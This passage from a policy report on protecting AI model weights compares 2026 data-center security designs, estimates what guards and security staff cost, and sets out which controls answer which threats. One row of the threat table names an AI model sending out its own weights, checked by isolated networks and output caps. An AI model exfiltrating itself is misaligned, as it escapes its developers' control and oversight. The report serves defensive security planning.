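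None of this prevents distillation, because the imitator needs only the answers the developer sells. The developer can limit each account's use and suspend customers who ask a suspicious number of questions, but a determined imitator may open many accounts.

### Three recent designs

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes capable states and sophisticated insiders as the threats leading AI data centers need to plan for. Three other 2026 publications propose or begin to develop ways to counter such threats at different kinds of site.

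Thiergart and colleagues designed their plan for a company whose AI systems do much of its research. Everything sensitive would be kept on an isolated network, which could connect several secure sites through encrypted links. Smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside that network would hold the weights. Each enclave would be within a single building and have a physical cap on outgoing data. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, so nobody could try out programs there, but researchers could experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network.

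Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave. They suggest removing a model's long working notes inside the enclave and sending out only its conclusions. They have not yet said how low the cap should be, and they warn that it might make training a single model across several sites impossible, because the sites exchange so much data as they train. One speculative alternative is for couriers to carry updates between sites every day on encrypted drives.

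RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference data centers covers only running finished models. It uses data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A diode that brings questions in can't carry weights out. The answers still have to leave, so the design also divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between them.

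In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the newer study's researchers believe that builders could achieve it today. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because a site with fixed software and few connections is much easier to defend than a laboratory where people train new models. The researchers recommend starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so no such site has yet faced a real attack.

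The federal government has begun work on broader guidance. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide an AI data center's computers into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They compare these zones with the ones in scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines. An AI data center's access zone does far more than a supercomputer's, and its storage may have to share models and data with outside systems.

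Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves out the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST plans to cover in related work. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. For now, a company that uses the draft will have to work out for itself how its guards and computer security team should cooperate.

| Design | Intended use | Main control on copying | Main limitation |
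|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Research, training and internal use | Isolated enclaves with a physical cap | No figure yet for the cap, and training across sites may be impossible |
| RAND's secure inference data center | Running finished models, mainly for national security and emergencies | Separated systems and one-way links | Fixed software and few connections |
| Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft | AI data centers in general | Separate zones for different functions | Leaves out guards, buildings and staff |

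### What guards cost

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories and plants, spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on its guard forces. A data center would need a much smaller force, whose cost is easy to estimate.

Staffing a guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. One guard can provide about 1,750 after leave, illness and training, so each post takes five guards. If a guard costs $150,000 a year including equipment and benefits, a post costs $750,000. Ten posts would need 50 guards and cost $7.5 million a year. Guards who train to fight off a military-style assault, as those at nuclear weapons sites do, would probably cost more.

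Technical controls also need staff. RAND's SL4 measures call for a security team of about 100 people, which would cost $40 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person. A large AI data center costs billions of dollars to build, so a developer that can afford one can afford both the guards and the security team.

The main obstacle is therefore probably disruption rather than money. The most effective controls against copying also slow research, limit where people can work and prevent some uses of the model. Guards cause little of this disruption and are easy to show to visitors and investors, so managers may be tempted to hire more of them and postpone the isolated network. On the earlier figures, that choice would not make the attacker's best route any harder.

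### Who acts first

Someone who can open the right cabinet could replace the capped cable with an ordinary one, or add a connection to the isolated network. Guards and locked racks protect the controls from such tampering. Regular inspections by people who know what the equipment should look like are just as important.

In most thefts, an operator should act before a guard does. If the monitoring software detects a large transfer, the operator should cut the connection or suspend the account at once. The operator can then tell the guards whom to look for, where the suspect was working and whether he may be carrying a drive. The guards can hold him between the two doors at the exit while somebody checks. They need written orders for this, and they need to practice with the operators, because a guard who hears only "an alarm in the server hall" may treat a mistaken employee as an armed intruder.

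The table sets out this division of labor. Its last column concerns special permission to use deadly force beyond the defense of people.

| Threat | First control to act | Guards' task | Would special permission to shoot help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in another country | Isolated network or output cap | None at the scene | No |
| Customer who imitates the model | Limits on accounts and suspension | None | No |
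| AI model that sends out its own weights | Isolated network or output cap | Keep people from adding connections | No |
| Employee who uploads the weights | Two-person authorization and output cap | Find and hold him after operators cut the connection | No |
| Employee with a drive | Disabled ports and a ban on devices | Search him and hold him at the exit | Rarely, and only if he has the sole stolen copy and nothing else can stop him |
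| Technician who tampers with a server | Locked racks and an expert escort | Check his identity and tools | No |
| Unarmed intruder in the server hall | Locks and alarms | Detain him while staff disconnect the machine | Rarely, for the same reason as with the employee |
| Robbers who stop a truck carrying encrypted weights | Encryption, with the keys sent separately | Escort the truck and protect the driver | No, if the keys are safe |
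| Armed raid | Strong doors and key erasure | Protect staff and delay the raiders | Very little, because self-defense usually applies |
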